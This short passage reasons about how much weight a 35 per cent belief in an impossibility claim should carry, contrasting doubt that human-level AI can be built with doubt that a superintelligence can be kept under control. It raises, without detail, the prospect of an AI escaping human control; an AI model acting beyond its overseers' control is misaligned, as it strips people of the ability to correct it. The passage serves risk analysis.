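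A 35 per cent belief in an impossibility claim justifies different decisions depending on the claim. A government that gives 35 per cent to the claim that nobody can build human-level AI would be unwise to cancel its preparations, because there is still a 65 per cent chance that somebody can. But a 35 per cent chance that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control is much more risk than most people would accept, and a developer who wanted to build one would first have to reduce that chance a great deal.
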